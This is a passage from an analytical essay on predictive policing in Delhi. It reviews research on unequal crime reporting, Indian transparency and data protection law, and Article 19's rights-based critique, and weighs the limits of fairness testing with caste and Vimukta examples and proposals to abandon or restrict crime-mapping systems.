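Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined the first part of this problem, unequal reporting, in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021). They simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using survey data on how often people in each district were victims of crime and how often they reported it. When a common type of hotspot model was trained only on reported crimes, its hotspots shifted from places with high crime and low reporting to places with more reporting, including some with only moderate crime. Some areas would therefore get too many police and others too few. This happened without any feedback loop, so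 relying on victims' reports does not make a forecast fair.

Delhi's call records cover only people who phoned, so they cannot show whether unequal reporting or misfiling has the larger effect. The Bogotá researchers could separate crime rates from reporting rates because their survey also included people who had not gone to the police.

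## How the paper entered Article 19's arguments and the Indian debate

The gaps in the evidence about Delhi's crime maps also cause a legal problem. In their paper, Marda and Narayan raise the question of indirect discrimination under the Indian constitution. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice looks neutral but burdens one group much more than others. A hotspot map could qualify because it shows only places and incidents but may still lead to more police being sent to poor or Muslim neighbourhoods. Marda and Narayan also criticise the exemptions for police under the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request government records.

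A resident who wanted to prove this would probably need records of where patrols went because of the map and whom they stopped, and she would struggle to get them. Vats (2022), in *Building the case for restricted use of predictive policing tools in India*, points out that the act exempts law enforcement agencies from disclosure to protect the state's "security interests". According to SFLC.in, authorities have often refused requests about predictive policing, citing commercial confidence or blanket exemptions, so the public can't see training data, accuracy targets, vendor contracts or operating procedures. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy also blamed the exemptions for how little anyone knew about the effect of CMAPS years after its announcement.

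Data protection law offers limited help. SFLC.in notes that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the government exempt its own agencies on broad grounds such as public order, and gives people no right to have a human review an automated decision. A hotspot can also affect people whose data the police don't hold, such as someone on a heavily patrolled street who has never dialled 100.

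Facial recognition is easier to challenge in court because people often know that an officer has photographed them. Vats writes that police in Hyderabad photographed S.Q. Masood in public, and that Masood wrote to question the practice but got no answer. SFLC.in reports that a petition in Masood's name, now before the Telangana High Court, challenges an app that lets officers compare faces with police databases.

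The paper also advises civil society groups dealing with opaque public systems. Marda outlined her own approach in an interview with Analytics India Magazine. She asks whether a system should exist at all and examines how police come to regard certain people as criminals. Groups can do some of this without access to the software, for instance by asking residents what happened when they called the police.

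### Article 19's argument about rights

Article 19 had published a closely related argument, *Governance with teeth* (2019), nine months before the Delhi paper appeared. It criticised two common responses to the harms of AI, ethical principles and technical research on fairness, accountability and transparency. It used predictive policing to show what the technical research left out. Developers might explain how they had kept an algorithm from discriminating without establishing who could demand an explanation, who was owed fairness or which institution would answer for mistakes.

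The report came out too early to cite the published paper, so it is evidence that Marda's employer shared her concerns, but not that the fieldwork had changed its position. Marda also wrote the introduction to APC's *Global Information Society Watch 2019*, a collection on AI, human rights and development that Article 19 co-published. *Governance with teeth* had described the FAT* conference as still very technical, and Marda and Narayan later presented an ethnographic study of a police mapping office there.

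In one of the report's examples, critics had pressed companies such as IBM and Amazon to make their facial recognition systems equally accurate for different racial groups. Article 19 asked whether an equally accurate system might still do more harm to groups that the authorities had long kept under surveillance. The same question arises in Delhi. Even if call takers recorded every call correctly, patrol officers could still be suspicious of poor boys with new motorbikes, and an accurate map might send more of those officers to the boys' streets.

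Article 19 proposed starting from human rights law, which identifies who holds rights and which governments or companies owe them duties. In Delhi, if a call taker dismissed a woman's harassment complaint, she would be the rights holder, and the police would owe her equal treatment and a remedy. This approach also depends on someone having the power to investigate. The report cites New York City's task force on automated decisions, which had expert members and adopted principles of fairness. A year after its creation, the task force could not do its work because it had no power to investigate the city's systems.

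The report recommended that governments assess the human rights impact of public AI systems, audit them continuously, tailor them to their setting and provide remedies for violations. These recommendations were milder than Marda's later conclusion that predictive policing systems should be scrapped, since a government could follow all of them and still keep such a system.

### Why a fairness test could miss the harm

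The paper also draws lessons for other countries in the Global South, starting from what a fairness test requires. A common kind of test compares a system's errors across groups. The tester needs reliable records of what happened and must know which group each person belongs to, and an institution must then act on the result, but Delhi falls short on all three.

Unreliable records can make an unfair system pass. If F is the number of crimes forecast in an area, R the number recorded and C the number committed, then

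F − C = (F − R) + (R − C)

A tester who has only police records can measure the gap between the forecast and the recorded crimes, but not the gap between the recorded crimes and those that actually happened. In an invented example, a poor area and a rich area each have 100 robberies. The police record 60 in the poor area and 90 in the rich area, and the system forecasts 58 and 87. The forecast seems fair when compared with the records, because it is only two robberies too low in the poor area and three too low in the rich one. Compared with the actual number of robberies, it is 42 too low in the poor area and 13 too low in the rich one.

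Knowing which groups to compare is also hard. *AI-based policing*, an essay by Sonavane and Bej for the AI Now Institute in New York, discusses the Vimukta communities, nomadic and semi-nomadic groups whom British rulers classed as criminal by birth under an 1871 law. India repealed the law in 1952, but police still keep registers of "habitual offenders" that list many people from these communities. The government has no official figure for the Vimukta population because it divides them among broader categories of disadvantaged castes and tribes.

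A test that used those broad categories could miss them. Suppose a category contains 1,000 people, 100 of them Vimukta, and a system flags half of the Vimukta members but only 10% of the others. It flags 140 people, or 14% of the category. If it flags 12% of everyone outside the category, the gap looks small, although a Vimukta person is about four times as likely to be flagged as someone outside the category.

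Removing caste from the data would not solve this because, as Sonavane and Bej argue, residence, profession and ancestry can all reveal it. They also warn against treating caste as the Indian equivalent of race. In the killings of a Dalit family at Khairlanji, for example, the attackers belonged to a locally dominant group that was itself marginalised, not to an upper caste.

DAKSH, an Indian legal research organisation, warned of historical and representational bias in police datasets and found that no Indian regulation governed the development, sale or use of AI. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues reached a similar view of Indian AI more generally in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), based on 36 interviews. They questioned whether Indian data was reliable enough for standard fairness methods, and thought that merely adapting those methods to local groups could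 create only the appearance of fairness.

The argument is sound, but "Global South" is a rough label for the places where it applies. Research on Oakland and Chicago showed that American police records are unreliable too, and New York's task force lacked the powers it needed. India has a national auditor who examined CMAPS and published the results. Anyone deciding whether a fairness test will work should look at the particular police force's records and oversight, wherever it is.

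A project at the University of Cambridge's Centre of Governance and Human Rights (CGHR) examines what is at stake when people treat officers' discretion as bias and data as truth. Some discretion is useful. For example, a call taker may use judgement to work out which lane a frightened caller means, and a stricter form with a fixed list of addresses could make the map less accurate.

### Whether to abandon, restrict or supervise it

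Marda argued in the interview that police should abandon predictive policing because it assumes past patterns of crime are a good guide to the future, and the records of those patterns come from discriminatory policing. She thought it was "not worth pursuing the optimization game" and wanted "more thoughtful and deliberate policing practices" instead. Santa Cruz in California banned predictive policing in 2020, and *Infrastructure shortcuts*, a book chapter that cites the Delhi paper, notes that some British and American forces have also stopped using it.

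The police can answer that they are short of staff and have to station their patrol vans somewhere. Maps of past calls help them decide where, and these maps predicted the next week's calls fairly well. Without a map, commanders would rely more on their own impressions, which could be worse. The policeman who blamed "Muslim areas" for Delhi's crime had a map in front of him that did not support his view.

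But he explained away what the map showed, so it could not correct his view. Technology does not always save staff time either. SFLC.in describes research that found that most alerts from the Safe City project's AI cameras were false and that the alerts overwhelmed understaffed control rooms. That is evidence against the cameras, though, and a monthly map of calls requires far less work from staff. Marda's proposal does not specify how commanders should place their vans without such a map.

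Vats takes a middle position, in which police would forecast the place, time and type of crime but never the offender or victim. Vats argues that a blanket ban would give up information that could help the authorities make dangerous neighbourhoods safer, including through community building and changes to the places where crimes occur.

Vats's main worry is preventive detention. Section 151 of India's Code of Criminal Procedure allowed police to arrest people without a warrant, normally for up to 24 hours, if they knew of a plan to commit certain offences and saw no other way to prevent them. A newer code has replaced it but keeps a similar power. Vats imagines software that gives a man called Ram a high risk score for committing a crime in North Delhi at noon. The police cannot get an explanation of the score from the software, so they cannot give Ram proper grounds for detaining him, and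 he has nothing specific to contest.

Forecasting only places would make such a detention less likely, but it would not fix Delhi's maps, which were already about places. Vats therefore also proposes that outside auditors examine each tool's data, code and accuracy and publish summaries, and that police get standard procedures and training that cover their own part in collecting data. These safeguards could help if the auditors also listened to calls and compared them with what call takers typed.

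Vats also proposes training algorithms only on the National Crime Records Bureau's figures for "principal offences", but this is harder to defend. Vats considers the figures relatively comprehensive, but also explains that they count only the most serious offence in each case, so a rape and murder counts only as a murder. They would be of little use for Delhi's street-crime maps, because the police never register most calls about snatching and theft as formal cases.

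Restrictions can also weaken over time. In 2018 the Delhi High Court allowed the police to use facial recognition to trace missing children. SFLC.in cites news reports that they later used it to screen crowds at political rallies and protests. Developments elsewhere also make it harder to separate the policing of places from the policing of people. Tech Policy Press' *India is building surveillance infrastructure on broken data and bad policing* reports that since 2021, some officers have been able to search a state crime database by pointing a phone at someone's face. Since 2025, some of them have also been able to see a person's bank accounts, family connections and travel records. When Delhi Police announced CMAPS, they promised handheld devices for looking up offenders.

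Sonavane and Bej doubt that transparency or impact assessments could make predictive policing fair, because caste affects both the police records and the social data that might replace them. They describe police rounding up scores of "habitual offenders", mostly from Vimukta communities, less than two weeks before the 2019 national election and questioning them about their friends, families and property. Software trained on registers of "habitual offenders" would treat past suspicion as evidence of future crime.

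This is a strong reason not to forecast who will offend, and Marda and Vats also oppose such forecasts. It is a weaker reason to reject maps of emergency calls, which don't need the registers. For those maps, the first thing to fix is call taking. Abandoning the maps would not be enough, because a call taker who dismisses a robbery in a slum harms the victim whether or not anyone later plots the call.

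### Claims that go beyond the fieldwork

Some later accounts attribute more to the Delhi research than the researchers observed. Vats fairly cites the paper as evidence that Indian crime data is incomplete and biased. Vats also writes that when police collected data for CMAPS, they recorded detailed information about calls from planned neighbourhoods but marked calls from marginalised areas at the local police station or across the whole settlement, which made the entire area look like a hotspot.

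Plotting calls at the police station instead of where they came from could badly distort a density map. Thirty calls from widely separated lanes should appear as 30 low peaks of risk, but if staff plotted them all at the station, the map would show a single peak 30 times as high. But Marda and Narayan studied handmade maps, so their research is better evidence of how those maps went wrong than of what the software did.

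SFLC.in cites the paper as evidence of a feedback loop between forecasts and police records. Marda and Narayan observed no algorithmic forecasts, so they could not have seen this loop operate. The American simulations are better evidence for it.

Narayan has also applied her concerns more widely. An Arab News article on AI in India quoted her as warning of harm to Dalits, Muslims and trans people. Her essay on the fieldwork contains little first-hand evidence on caste and does not discuss trans people.

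Other writers have described CMAPS as if the police had built everything they announced. A blog post published by the London School of Economics describes the system as collecting data every three minutes from the space agency's satellites, past crime records and Dial 100. In 2019, the auditors found a much more modest system, and the space agency's role in the project was to develop the software.
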